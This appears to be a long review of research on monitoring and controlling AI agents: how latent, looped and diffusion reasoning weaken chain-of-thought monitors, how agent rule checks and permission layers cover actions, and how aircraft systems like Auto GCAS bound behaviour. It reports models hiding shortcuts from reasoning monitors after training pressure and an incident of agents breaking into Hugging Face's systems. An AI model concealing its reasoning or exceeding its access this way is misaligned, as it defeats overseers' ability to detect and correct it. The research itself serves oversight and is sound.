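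OpenAI's own tests found that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than that of earlier models. The company attributes this to Astra's greater ability, not to the loops. *Astra is hard to monitor*, an analysis from September 2026, accepts that ability explains much of the decline but argues that the decline is too steep for ability to explain all of it. One piece of evidence is an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that Astra can solve mathematics problems that take people about 30 minutes without any written reasoning, whereas the trend pointed to five to nine minutes. The Institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the estimate. Outsiders cannot settle the question because OpenAI does not give the public access to the mode without reasoning.

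### Latent chain of thought

In a latent chain of thought, the model feeds the activations from its last layer back in as the next input, without turning them into a token. It still reasons in steps, but the steps are lists of numbers. This takes fewer steps than written reasoning, so it uses less compute.

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared monitors on four versions of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. One version wrote out its reasoning, one answered directly, and two, CODI and SIM-CoT, reasoned in latent steps. CODI learned only to reach the right answer and to match a written-reasoning version's activations just before the answer. SIM-CoT also learned to make each latent step correspond to a written one, with a decoder trained to recover the text.

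The monitors had to detect when a hint had changed the model's answer. A typical hint was "I think the answer is 1020 but I'm curious to hear what you think". The researchers ran every question with and without the hint, so they knew when it had changed the answer, but the monitors saw only the version with the hint. Not all the models followed hints at first, and a correct hint lowered the latent models' accuracy in maths, so the researchers first trained every model to use the hints.

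The table gives each monitor's AUROC on the kind of questions it was trained on, and on a different set of questions of the same general type.

| Version | What the monitor used | Maths | New maths set | Common sense | New common-sense set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Reasoning and answer | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Written reasoning | Activations | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
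| CODI | Answer only | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| CODI | Latent steps turned into words | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| CODI | Activations | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | Latent steps turned into words | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| SIM-CoT | Activations | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

Written reasoning gave the text monitor a clear advantage in maths but none on common-sense questions. Ferreira and colleagues attribute this to contradictions between the reasoning and the answer. When the hint had changed a maths answer, the answer contradicted the last step of the written calculation 79 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent otherwise. A model can find plausible reasons for almost any answer to a common-sense question, so the reasoning there failed to mention the chosen answer in only 26 per cent of hint-driven cases, compared with 7 per cent of the rest. To test this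 explanation, the researchers replaced the reasoning in the hint-driven cases with reasoning from other questions, and the monitor's AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

The researchers tried two ways to turn latent steps into words. The first, the "logit lens", applies the model's output layer to a latent step to see which tokens it is closest to. On maths problems, it often recovered numbers from the calculation and nearly closed the gap with written reasoning. On common-sense questions, it produced mostly unreadable fragments. The second, SIM-CoT's purpose-built decoder, did no better, and on common-sense questions it gave the same empty phrase about "People" for every step. Training a model to have decodable steps therefore did not make it easier to monitor.

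Probes on the activations behind the final answer were the most consistent monitors. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that latent reasoning is not necessarily less monitorable, and that the task and the monitor's access to the model matter more. The scores reasonably support this, but probes have a much narrower reach than monitors that read text. Probes on the latent versions also had the largest drop in performance when the common-sense questions changed, and SIM-CoT's did little better than guessing.

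The experiment used a model with about a billion weights on short problems, so it cannot show what would happen with a large model that does most of its thinking in latent steps. Earlier work found that removing the latent steps from models like the one tested does not reduce their accuracy on common-sense questions, so there may have been little hidden reasoning to detect.

### Text diffusion

A text diffusion model starts with a block of random tokens and repeatedly revises the whole block until it settles. DiffusionGemma, from Google DeepMind, works on 256 tokens at a time and takes up to 48 rounds. Each round passes on the current tokens, which are readable, along with a list of numbers for each position that nobody can read directly. Each list is an average of the numbers that represent the candidate words, weighted by the probability the model gives each word. If the model gives "cat"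 a probability of 0.6 and "dog" 0.4, the list is 0.6 times the numbers for "cat" plus 0.4 times those for "dog".

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) calculates DiffusionGemma's depth in two ways. If the blends count as unreadable, all 48 rounds form one hidden computation with a depth of up to 608,016, which is 28.6 times the depth of the Gemma 4 model it is based on (21,235). If the blends count as readable, the depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times that of the Gemma 4 model. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds, so the higher figure is a worst case.

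To decide between the two, the researchers let each round pass on only the eight most likely candidates at each position, or only those with a probability above 0.03. With either limit, DiffusionGemma did as well as before on coding, maths and science benchmarks, so it does not need any information in the rest of the blend. On 800 prompts from real users, most candidates above the 0.03 threshold were the word that finally appeared at that position or nearby, or a similar word. Monitors also did about as well with DiffusionGemma as with Gemma 4 on standard tests.

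This is good evidence that a new design can keep most of the benefit of written reasoning. However, establishing this required access to the model's internals, and Engels and colleagues warn that the result depends on particular choices, including a step that pulls the blends towards the representations of real words. A similar model given a lot of training purely on results might turn out differently. Sheffield and colleagues also use a stricter definition, under which added-up word representations do not count as readable text.

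Readable snapshots also do not fully explain how the model got from one to the next. A standard model writes its reasoning in order, so earlier words cannot depend on later ones. In DiffusionGemma, every token in the block can change in every round, so the model may settle on a conclusion first and fill in the steps towards it afterwards. A monitor that reads only the finished text would not detect this.

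### How training changes what the text reveals

Written reasoning can become less informative without any change to the architecture. Google described a case in October, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) and the longer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the passage of the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), this was a small run and not part of any production model, so its figures do not describe Argon itself.

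During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the number of shortcuts grew at the same rate as the signs of them, 100 at the start would have become 126 by the end, with unmentioned ones rising from about 11 to 46 and mentioned ones falling from about 89 to 80. A developer who relied on the written reasoning would then have seen a slight improvement while the behaviour got worse.

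In a comparable run, Google hid the reasoning from the grading process, and the amount of writing about shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, although the comparison covers only two small runs. The comparison also shows that a text monitor can fail while it remains properly attached and the opaque depth is unchanged. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, Anthropic has also reported accidentally putting such pressure on written reasoning, so the mistake is evidently easy to make.

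### The case for keeping reasoning readable

Korbak and colleagues argued that the industry should work together to preserve the monitoring of written reasoning. This suggests avoiding architectures that let a model reason at length without text (latent reasoning), as Brown-Cohen and colleagues also propose. The proposal has some practical support from the investigation of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that they relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning, and that latent reasoning would have greatly undermined their work.

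Sheffield and colleagues want developers to publish the opaque depth of their models. This would take little effort, since the free tool from Brown-Cohen and colleagues needs only seconds to calculate an upper bound, though its bounds for the Gemma 3 models were about 28 per cent higher than hand calculations. To protect trade secrets, a company could state its model's depth as a multiple of the depth of a model with a public design. Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 is similar but less useful, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's architecture either.

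Some researchers think the concern about loops is misplaced. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka points out that reused layers add computation before the next token just as ordinary layers do, and that a larger model would have the same effect. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) agrees where the depth is equal, but notes that a developer can train a looped model with few loops and increase the number afterwards, perhaps with only a little more training. Making an ordinary model deeper slows its training and raises the cost, and nobody can add layers once it is in use. The ability to add loops later is a reason to limit and report their maximum number, and a weaker reason to rule out looped models altogether.

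The experiments do not show that readable architectures are reliably easier to monitor, which is another objection to the argument for caution. However, they hardly test the main worry. The looped and latent models were too small to carry out long plans in their activations, and DiffusionGemma passed its tests because its hidden states turned out to be mostly words. The argument for caution still rests largely on the theory, which describes what a deep enough model could do but does not predict what one will do.

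Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge that the measure gives the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro a high figure because of long chains of very minor calculations, which they consider a flaw in the definition. A limit on depth would also not have prevented what happened in Google's training run, and if OpenAI is right about Astra, most of the decline there has come from models that need to write less. A developer who wants to keep written reasoning useful therefore has to watch training and test the monitors directly, as well as limit depth.

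Competition may be the hardest problem. Latent reasoning is cheaper, so a company that gives it up spends more while everyone benefits. OpenAI has said it will not accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are aligned, but *Astra is hard to monitor* calls the commitment vague because it doesn't name the limit. Several OpenAI researchers have called for a commitment shared by all the leading developers, and Pachocki wants mandatory safety standards enforced by outside auditors.

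Opinions differ on how long such an agreement would be worth having. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who helped define opaque serial depth, expects this kind of monitoring to last about four more years, according to a critic's summary, *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*. He expects alternatives to transformers to perform worse for now, partly because developers can train transformers in parallel. *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that this kind of monitoring will last less than a year if rising ability alone explains Astra's decline and nobody finds a way to reverse it.

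## Reviews and measurements of how much agent controls cover

An experiment on one agent tests the rules that researchers chose to write and the actions they thought to intercept. It can show that a control works in those cases, but not how many rules the control cannot express or how many actions never reach it. In 2026, several groups began counting both for agents built on language models.

### Benchmarks without rules

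In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), Hong, She and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University reviewed 80 benchmarks that test the safety or security of tool-using agents. They looked for rules precise enough that someone could tell from a record of the agent's actions whether it had obeyed them. They also separated general-purpose agents, which have broad tools such as a browser or a command line, from agents with a fixed task and a known set of tools.

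| What the benchmark states | General-purpose agents | Fixed-task agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 38 | 11 | 49 |
| Only goals with undefined terms, such as refusing anything "unsafe" | 14 | 5 | 19 |
| Verifiable rules for a single task | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Verifiable rules for everything the agent does | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Unclear | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Of the 80 benchmarks, 68 (85 per cent) contain no verifiable requirement. Most of these rely on the agent's common sense, but what counts as common sense differs between benchmarks. In one, the agent must always ask before sharing private information, while in another it must judge whether the social setting makes sharing suitable. Hong and colleagues found two nearly identical questions about a sales lead in one benchmark. The agent was supposed to answer one and refuse the other on privacy grounds, so no rule could satisfy both without a change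 to the benchmark.

A good score on such a benchmark is weak evidence of which rules a control can enforce. However, the review covers research benchmarks, and a company running an agent may have a much more detailed policy.

### Which rules a program can enforce

Hong and colleagues then examined the rules of three fixed-task agents: an airline customer-service agent, an in-car voice assistant, and an assistant for electronic medical records. They excluded statements that only gave information or that no action by the agent could satisfy. They counted each remaining requirement as enforceable if ordinary program code could enforce it with at least one of six kinds of check. Four of these are simple: testing a tool call's inputs against stored data, fixing the format of the model's output, having ordinary software ask the user for confirmation, and replying from a template. The other two,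 which track the order of events and the flow of information, take more work.

One enforceable rule forbids the agent to cancel a trip that the customer has already partly flown. A program can check the booking before the cancellation tool runs and block the call. Another rule, against offering compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it, is unenforceable because somebody has to judge whether a message like "You made me miss my sister's wedding" is a request. The researchers suggest a cruder rule that a program could enforce: block the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". That would turn away customers who ask in other words.

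| Agent | Requirements considered | Enforceable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service | 51 | 42 | 82% |
| Car assistant | 18 | 17 | 94% |
| Medical records | 57 | 34 | 60% |
| Total | 126 | 93 | 74% |

Simple checks were enough for 88 of the 93 enforceable requirements, or 95 per cent. The other five were all in the medical policy. That policy is the weakest part of the evidence, because the benchmark had none and the researchers had language models write one. Without the medical policy, 59 of 69 requirements are enforceable, or 86 per cent.

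These figures apply to cases where whoever writes the checks can also change the tools. The airline's cancellation tool originally took only a ticket number, so a check could not tell whether the ticket belonged to the customer who was asking. The researchers gave 6 of the 16 airline tools and 6 of the 8 medical tools extra inputs so that checks could make such distinctions. An airline can change its own software this way, but an outsider who can only intercept calls may not be able to enforce as many rules.

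### Effects on the agent's work

Hong and colleagues ran each agent with and without the checks to find out whether the checks made it less useful. In the medical test, they used checks for 23 of the 34 enforceable requirements, because most of the others needed medical knowledge the researchers lacked.

| Agent and model | Runs that broke a rule without checks | Tasks completed without checks | Tasks completed with checks |
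|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the checks in place, no run broke any of the rules they covered. This was guaranteed, because the same code both blocks and counts violations. Task completion is more informative, and it rose in every row. The airline gains could be chance, since that test had only 50 tasks and GPT-5 completed one more. The medical gain is also less impressive than it looks, because another version of that agent, which wrote its own web requests, completed 64 per cent of its tasks without checks. The results are good evidence that these checks did no serious harm, but weaker evidence that they generally help.

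Hong and colleagues think the checks helped because a refusal told the agent which rule it had broken, so it could try something else. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) found some support for this with five smaller models on a wider set of customer-service tasks. The models completed 72.7 per cent of the tasks without checks, 70.9 per cent when refusals came with an explanation, and 68.9 per cent when refusals gave no reason. Only the drop from 72.7 to 68.9 per cent was statistically significant, so the difference between the two kinds of refusal could be chance.

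The choice of policy can affect task completion far more than the wording of a refusal does. In another test, Sankar and colleagues let agents read records but not change them. Completion of legitimate tasks fell from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent overall, but it hardly changed in the telecom tasks, which rarely required the agent to change anything.

### Fixed tasks and open-ended ones

The figure of 74 per cent applies to agents with a fixed task and a known set of tools. All five benchmarks with verifiable rules for everything the agent does test such agents, and the review found none for general-purpose agents. An engineer at an airline can write down what must be true before each of the agent's tools runs. This doesn't work for a command line, because that one tool can delete a file, send a message or start another program. Sankar and colleagues tested their software on agents that attackers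 tried to misdirect. Of the calls it stopped, 13 per cent used tools whose effects it could not model, such as general shell commands. It stopped these calls for that reason, whether or not they were harmful.

General-purpose agents often have written rules, but many depend on where the agent is working. Only about 22 per cent of the rules that Zheng and colleagues collected for coding agents concerned something a computer system could observe and were specific enough to become a check as written. Most of the others required knowledge of the project or the current task, such as whether the user has approved a change.

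Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, extracted 1,759 rules from the contributor documents of 12 open-source projects. Of these, 989 concerned evidence that a program can inspect. Removing optional advice and rules outside a contributor's control left 823, of which only 12 resembled a rule in another project. Some rules conflicted. For example, Django requires an issue number in commit messages (the notes that accompany each change to the code), while Flask forbids one.

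A rule set written for one project will therefore seldom suit another, but writing a new one may no longer take much work. Dang and colleagues had a language model turn all 823 rules into short programs, and human reviewers accepted 87.2 per cent of a sample of 150. These programs audit an agent's work afterwards and do not block anything. The shares in these two studies cannot be compared directly with 74 per cent, because each study excluded different kinds of rules.

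Asking users to set permissions doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposals and 5 commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between approving actions repeatedly and trusting an opaque automated reviewer. Permissions that users set in advance may also not suit later situations.

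An organisation can instead restrict everything an agent does on a computer. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 tasks with limited network access, mostly read-only files and no administrator rights. Every agent's success rate fell, by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by between 16 and 167 per cent. Seven tasks became impossible because they required something the restrictions forbade. Those seven can account for at most 7.9 points of any agent's loss, so most of the agents also failed at tasks they could still have done. The agents received only ordinary system errors, with no explanation of the policy, which may have worsened their results.

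General-purpose tools are too popular to treat as a special case. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study for the UK AI Security Institute, used a language model to classify 177,436 public tools for agents. General-purpose tools, which give access to open-ended environments such as a browser or a whole computer, made up 14 per cent of the tools but 45 per cent of the downloads. Downloads are only a rough guide to use, and human experts agreed with the model's classifications 72 per cent of the time.

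### Breadth of coverage and meaning

A rule has no effect on actions that never reach the check that enforces it. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026) identified 15 kinds of path by which an agent's decision can take effect, and worked out which of them a control can check, depending on where it is placed. They compared eight designs, including one with no control. The table shows four of the other seven.

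| Position of the control | Kinds of path checked, out of 15 | What the control can read |
|---|---|---|
| Basic gateway between the agent and its tools | 1 | The content of each request |
| The agent framework's own permission system | 5 | The tool's name, its inputs and the session |
| Permission system and gateway together | 5 | Everything in the two rows above |
| Operating-system kernel | Up to 13 | File names, network addresses and which program acted |

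A control in the kernel, the core of the operating system, has by far the broadest coverage but provides the least information about what an action means. For example, an airline may have a rule that customers can cancel only their own tickets. A permission system can detect that the agent is trying to use the cancellation tool, and on which ticket. A kernel control may detect only that a program has contacted the airline's server, which would look much the same if the agent were checking a departure time. It also records the activity of unrelated programs on the same computer.

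Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining controls in different layers, but the benefit depends on which layers are combined. Adding a gateway to a permission system provides more information but does not cover any more kinds of path. A permission system and a kernel control complement each other better because each can check something the other cannot.

The counts give every kind of path equal weight, however often an agent uses it. If an airline's agent can act only through tools behind a gateway, it may have only the one kind of path that the gateway checks. A general-purpose coding agent can use many more kinds, so a low count is a more serious weakness for a control on that agent.

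Most of the counts come from analysing the designs. To test them, Toyoda and colleagues had agent software carry out the same 15 actions under each design, and compared each control's log with an independent record from the kernel. This is a good method because the kernel record can show actions that the control missed. The results matched the analysis except for the kernel control, but the actions covered only four of the 15 kinds of path.

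The kernel control they tested was ActPlane, built by Zheng and colleagues. A control in its position could in principle check all 15 actions, but ActPlane checked 7, because a kernel control checks only the operations its developers have connected it to. ActPlane also loaded on just one of the three kernel versions the researchers tried, so even a control that works with any agent can depend on the computer's kernel version.

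### Coverage and correctness

Toyoda and colleagues count an action as checked if it passes a point where the control can evaluate it, even if the control then makes the wrong decision, such as when a faulty rule allows harm or blocks legitimate work.

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, extended the medical policy from Hong and colleagues' study. They had language models translate the policy into a much wider set of formal rules than the 23 in the original test, then replayed recorded runs to see what the new rules would have blocked. The agent tried to write data in 86 of the 300 runs that used the original checks on ordinary tasks, and the new rules would have blocked 85 of those 86.

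Mondl and colleagues present this as evidence of better coverage, and the agent may have kept breaking rules that the original checks left out. But none of the tasks was designed to provoke a violation, and the researchers did not measure how many tasks an agent could complete under the new rules. Unless the agent could learn from the refusals how to comply, it would be able to do little except look things up.

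*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) gives a clearer example of a rule that went wrong. A telecom company's policy said to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. A language model turned this into a rule that blocked payment requests for overdue bills, which are the bills that need them. In recorded runs where the agent had completed its task without checks, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests.

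Other faults are visible in the rule itself. One rule required customers to log in before the agent used any tool, including the tools needed to log them in. Simple automatic tests found structural faults in 29 of the 79 rules the model drafted for an airline and 7 of the 53 it drafted for a retailer. These tests could not have caught the payment rule, because its structure was sound. Yu and colleagues caught it by replaying the recorded runs. This method needs records of the particular agent at work and can test only the rules that come up in them.

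## The record from aircraft, drones, robots and medical devices

Researchers can test a software agent's checks on recorded runs with little effort. Moving an enforcement technique to another aircraft takes flight tests, sometimes new hardware, and usually years. One of the best-documented cases is Auto GCAS, the system that levels an F-16's wings and pulls up when a crash is imminent. The US Air Force Research Laboratory, NASA and Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, developed it together.

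Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Air Force Magazine. Before Auto GCAS, engineers gave the F-16 six warning systems, but the accident rate per flight hour did not change. A warning cannot help a pilot who has passed out, and pilots ignored or switched off systems that warned them too early.

### How Auto GCAS predicts a recovery

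Auto GCAS asks whether the aircraft could still avoid the ground if it began to recover now. Griffin, Turner and colleagues (2012), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations*, describe a cycle that the software repeats throughout the flight:

1. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5 g.
2. It uses the aircraft's satellite position and a stored terrain map to scan the ground ahead, usually in a fan shape that bends into any turn.
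3. It divides the scanned area into strips across the flight path and takes the highest point in each, which gives a side view of the terrain.
4. It lays the predicted path over this side view. If the two touch anywhere, it commands the recovery.

A simplified calculation shows why a fixed trigger altitude would work badly. Suppose an aircraft with its wings level is diving at an angle *γ* and a constant speed *v*, and starts to pull 5 g at once. Its path turns upwards at a rate of (5 − cos *γ*)*g*/*v*, while it loses height at a rate of *v* sin *γ*. Dividing the second rate by the first and integrating until the aircraft is level gives

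height lost = (*v*²/*g*) ln((5 − cos *γ*)/4).

At 200 metres per second, the aircraft loses about 134 m of altitude recovering from a 30-degree dive and 480 m recovering from a 60-degree dive. At 300 metres per second, recovering from the 60-degree dive takes 1,080 m. A trigger at 500 m would therefore interrupt a harmless shallow dive and act far too late in the fast, steep one.

The developers set Auto GCAS to act when the pilot would have between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds left to react. Pilots in the tests didn't want to come within about 1.5 seconds of impact, so the system should rarely take over from a pilot who is in control. Because it acts so late, it needs an accurate position, a terrain map, a model of how this type of aircraft pulls up, and enough authority over the controls to carry out the manoeuvre.

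Griffin and colleagues list three requirements for Auto GCAS, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the mission, and prevent collisions. The system stays inactive if preventing a collision might violate either of the first two. It also goes into standby when the landing gear is down, because landing involves flying towards the ground. The developers studied an automatic recovery for landings and concluded that it would be difficult to integrate and might often trigger needlessly.

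### The record of saves

The US Air Force began installing Auto GCAS on its newer F-16s in September 2014. *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (NEWSru.co.il, 2026) quotes the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division as saying that the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s by December 2026. Israel is about to install it on its F-16s under a contract worth tens of millions of dollars.

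Some of these cases leave little doubt that the system prevented a crash. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes a student pilot who lost consciousness during a high-speed manoeuvre. The system rolled the aircraft upright and began to pull up as he regained consciousness. But a count of saves leaves out crashes that the system failed to prevent and recoveries that were not needed.

### F-16s without software to modify

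The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) reached the newer F-16s as a software update, but only because the Air Force had already upgraded the aircraft's hardware for other reasons. An early version in the 1980s used a radar that measured only the height directly below the aircraft, so it could not detect a mountain ahead. Engineers replaced the radar with a terrain map in 1992 and demonstrated the system on an ordinary F-16 in 1998, but the necessary hardware was still too expensive. Upgrades between 2000 and 2005 put suitable hardware on much of the fleet, and the developers could then add Auto GCAS without further changes to the aircraft.

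F-16s built before the Block 40 version have analog flight-control computers. Their circuits combine the pilot's inputs with sensor readings and move the control surfaces, so there is no program to update. In 2012 about 1,400 of these aircraft were flying, 400 of them in the US Air Force. Changing the circuits would have required extensive new safety testing, and replacing the computer would have cost more than the programme could afford.

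The engineers put a digital processor card in a spare slot in each of the computer's four redundant sections. They also had to redesign the motherboard, alter the power supplies, link the four new cards, and connect the computer to the aircraft's other electronics.

The new cards also needed enough control over the aircraft. Auto GCAS on newer F-16s works through autopilot software inside the flight-control computer, but on older ones the autopilot is a separate unit, and the flight-control computer limits how strongly it can steer. The engineers therefore had the new cards add their commands to the signals from the pilot's stick and pedals before those signals reach the old circuits. If an unconscious pilot's weight pushes the stick forward by 2 units and the recovery needs 5 units back, the cards add 7 units back. Leaving the old circuits unchanged avoids most of the cost of recertifying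 them.

The Air Force reported nearly 100 automatic recoveries with the modified computer in a simulator, with results very close to those from digital F-16s (Woodard 2013, *Collision Avoidance Technology Expands to F-16 Aircraft*). Norris later reported in *USAF Approves Collision Avoidance For ANG F-16s* that the Air Force had approved equipping more than 300 older Air National Guard aircraft. Lockheed Martin announced that flight tests were complete and that it expected the system to enter service on these aircraft in 2020.

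It is unclear whether this happened on time. In 2022, Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* reported that roughly two-thirds of F-16s had Auto GCAS, citing the Air Force Safety Center. Lockheed Martin had said that more than 600 newer F-16s had the system. If those 600 had it and 300 older ones did not, the share would be two-thirds. These figures are rough, but they suggest that many of the older aircraft still lacked the system ten years after the engineers had built the first modified computers.

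An outside company with a good collision-avoidance program would have had an even harder time installing it on the F-16, because it would probably have needed BAE Systems' cooperation. BAE makes the aircraft's flight-control computer and owns all data rights to it, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to upgrade Taiwan F-16 flight-control computer avionics*.

### The F-35 and the F-22

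Auto GCAS was much easier to adapt to the F-35, which comes from the same manufacturer as the F-16 and has digital flight controls. A source familiar with the programme told Jane's that the two versions are "inherently the same", with changes to fit the F-35's flight software.

The move still required feasibility studies, integration work and a flight-test programme. *F-35 AGCAS recommended for fielding* (Casem, 2019) reports that a squadron at Edwards Air Force Base tested the system on the F-35A, the Air Force's version, and recommended it for service seven years ahead of schedule. The F-35C needed separate tests, according to NAVAIR, the US Navy's aviation command. Installation on the F-35A began in July 2019, nearly five years after the first F-16s received the system, according to Lockheed Martin's *Life Saving Anti-Collision Software Integrated into First F-35s* (2019). Priorities may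 have affected the date as much as engineering did, since four members of Congress had written to ask the defence secretary to speed up the work.

The F-22 programme kept the system's automatic recovery but replaced the terrain scan with a minimum altitude that the pilot sets. This is simpler, and over the sea it may protect nearly as well. Over mountains, it works only if the pilot sets the minimum high enough, because a 3,000-foot minimum does not protect against a 4,000-foot ridge.

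The change also made the system's record harder to assess. The Air Force Safety Center counts three F-22 saves, in 2016, 2020 and 2021, while Lockheed Martin counts only the one in 2020. In the 2016 case, the pilot recovered the aircraft himself after an alert. Part of the disagreement comes from different conclusions within the Defense Department. Lockheed Martin also told Popular Science that there was too little data from the fixed-floor software to do the analysis it normally does on F-16s. Counting a save means judging what would have happened without the system, which requires recorded data that the adapted version may not supply.

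### A technique that waited for a data link

Mid-air collisions cause about 24 per cent of F-16 losses, so the same developers built a system that avoids other aircraft as well as the ground. Because a pull-up could cause a mid-air collision, the software for avoiding aircraft chooses among nine manoeuvres. The aircraft exchange data continuously and coordinate which manoeuvre each will make.

The combined system passed flight tests in 2017 but did not enter service. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*, from about 2021, explains that the system needed a fast, encrypted data link and that the link used in the tests was unsuitable for regular service. The laboratory expected the same problem with the F-35.

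| Move | What it required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS to newer F-16s | Software, after earlier hardware upgrades | In service from 2014 |
| To older F-16s | New processor cards, motherboard, wiring and software | Flight tested, with service expected in 2020 |
| To the F-35 | Adapted software and new flight tests | In service from 2019 |
| To the F-22 | The recovery manoeuvre, with a fixed floor in place of the terrain scan | On all active F-22s by 2022 |
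| Combined ground and air system to the F-16 | A fast, encrypted data link | Flight tested in 2017, still waiting about 2021 |

The laboratory had a reason to publicise this obstacle, because it wanted the military to remove it. Engineers who decide that an aircraft cannot host a technique have little reason to publicise that finding. The public record therefore probably includes a larger share of the successful moves than of the abandoned ones, so the table does not show how often moves succeed.

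### What the aviation standard requires

The standards organisation ASTM has turned this kind of design into general requirements in its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). The standard is mainly for drones, though parts of it can apply to crewed aircraft. It describes how to use a component that has not gone through the usual aviation certification, such as a neural network or a commercial product whose source code is unavailable. Auto GCAS is one of its worked examples, with the pilot as the uncertified component.

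The designer must surround that component with four trusted parts. An input manager checks incoming data for errors and inconsistencies. A safety monitor watches the component's commands, the aircraft's behaviour, or both. A recovery function supplies safe commands, and a switch ensures that exactly one source controls the output at any moment. This is close to Simplex, with more attention to whether the monitor's data can be trusted. The designer must also account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

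The standard defines coverage as the set of conditions in which the protection works. If *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on are the conditions in which each recovery function can keep the aircraft safe, and *M*₁, *M*₂ and so on are those in which each monitor can detect trouble, then

coverage = (*R*₁ ∪ *R*₂ ∪ …) ∩ (*M*₁ ∪ *M*₂ ∪ …).

Suppose a drone's monitor works wherever the drone has a satellite position. One recovery function flies the drone home in winds of up to 10 metres per second, and another opens a parachute, which needs a height of at least 40 metres. In a wind of 12 metres per second, the parachute can still protect the drone at a height of 100 metres, but at 20 metres neither function works, although the monitor still detects the danger. Under a bridge with no satellite signal, the monitor doesn't work, so the drone is unprotected even in calm air. The standard requires the designer to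 work out these limits and to ensure that the protection is used only within them.

The standard lists as a benefit that a developer can update the uncertified component after certification with little further approval work. Hobbs and colleagues describe the same independence from the controller. But an existing drone may need a redesign to provide trusted data, a place for the switch and a recovery function that is ready when the monitor selects it. ASTM cautions that the architecture may not suit every case.

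### Recovery on other machines

An action that keeps one system safe may not work for another, even if the other has the right interfaces. A heavily loaded C-130 transport cannot always climb over a mountain as a fighter can. The developers of Auto GCAS have done early research on a sideways escape for such aircraft, which would require predicting the flight path differently and scanning a wider area of terrain.

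A safety monitor on an automatic insulin pump has to stop delivery well before blood sugar gets too low, because insulin already in the body keeps working for hours and the pump cannot remove it. Stopping for too long is also dangerous, because a person with type 1 diabetes needs some insulin all the time. A monitor moved to another pump would need at least a record of how much insulin the pump has delivered and when. A shared message format could carry that information between products from different makers, but the right moment to stop would still depend on the patient and the type of insulin.

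### Robots

The message-dropping monitor that Luckcuck described works on robots whose programs communicate through common messaging software. The best-known example is the Robot Operating System (ROS), an open-source framework in which some programs publish messages and others subscribe to them. The ROSMonitoring tool places monitors between these programs.

A robot built on other software needs a different connection, even if it has the same arms and wheels. Even with ROS, the monitor has no message to drop if one program both reads the camera and drives the motors. Luckcuck says decision-making components that use explicit rules are easier to inspect than neural networks, so he recommends limiting the hard-to-inspect components and using the architecture to contain their failures.

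*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes such an architecture for robots directed by AI agents. The agent plans the task but can act only by requesting "capability packages", separate units of robot behaviour. A layer between the agent and the packages checks each request against a policy, monitors the action as it runs, and can stop it, start a recovery or hand control to a person. Unlike AgentSpec's household-robot rules, which check each planned step before it starts, this layer also acts during the step.

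The researchers tested the design in 1,000 randomised simulation trials. It intercepted 96.2 per cent of unauthorised actions, but other methods that check actions beforehand did equally well. It did better than they did when conditions changed during an action. Unsafe actions then continued in 22.2 per cent of cases, down from 100 per cent, and none of the five comparison methods detected problems at that stage.

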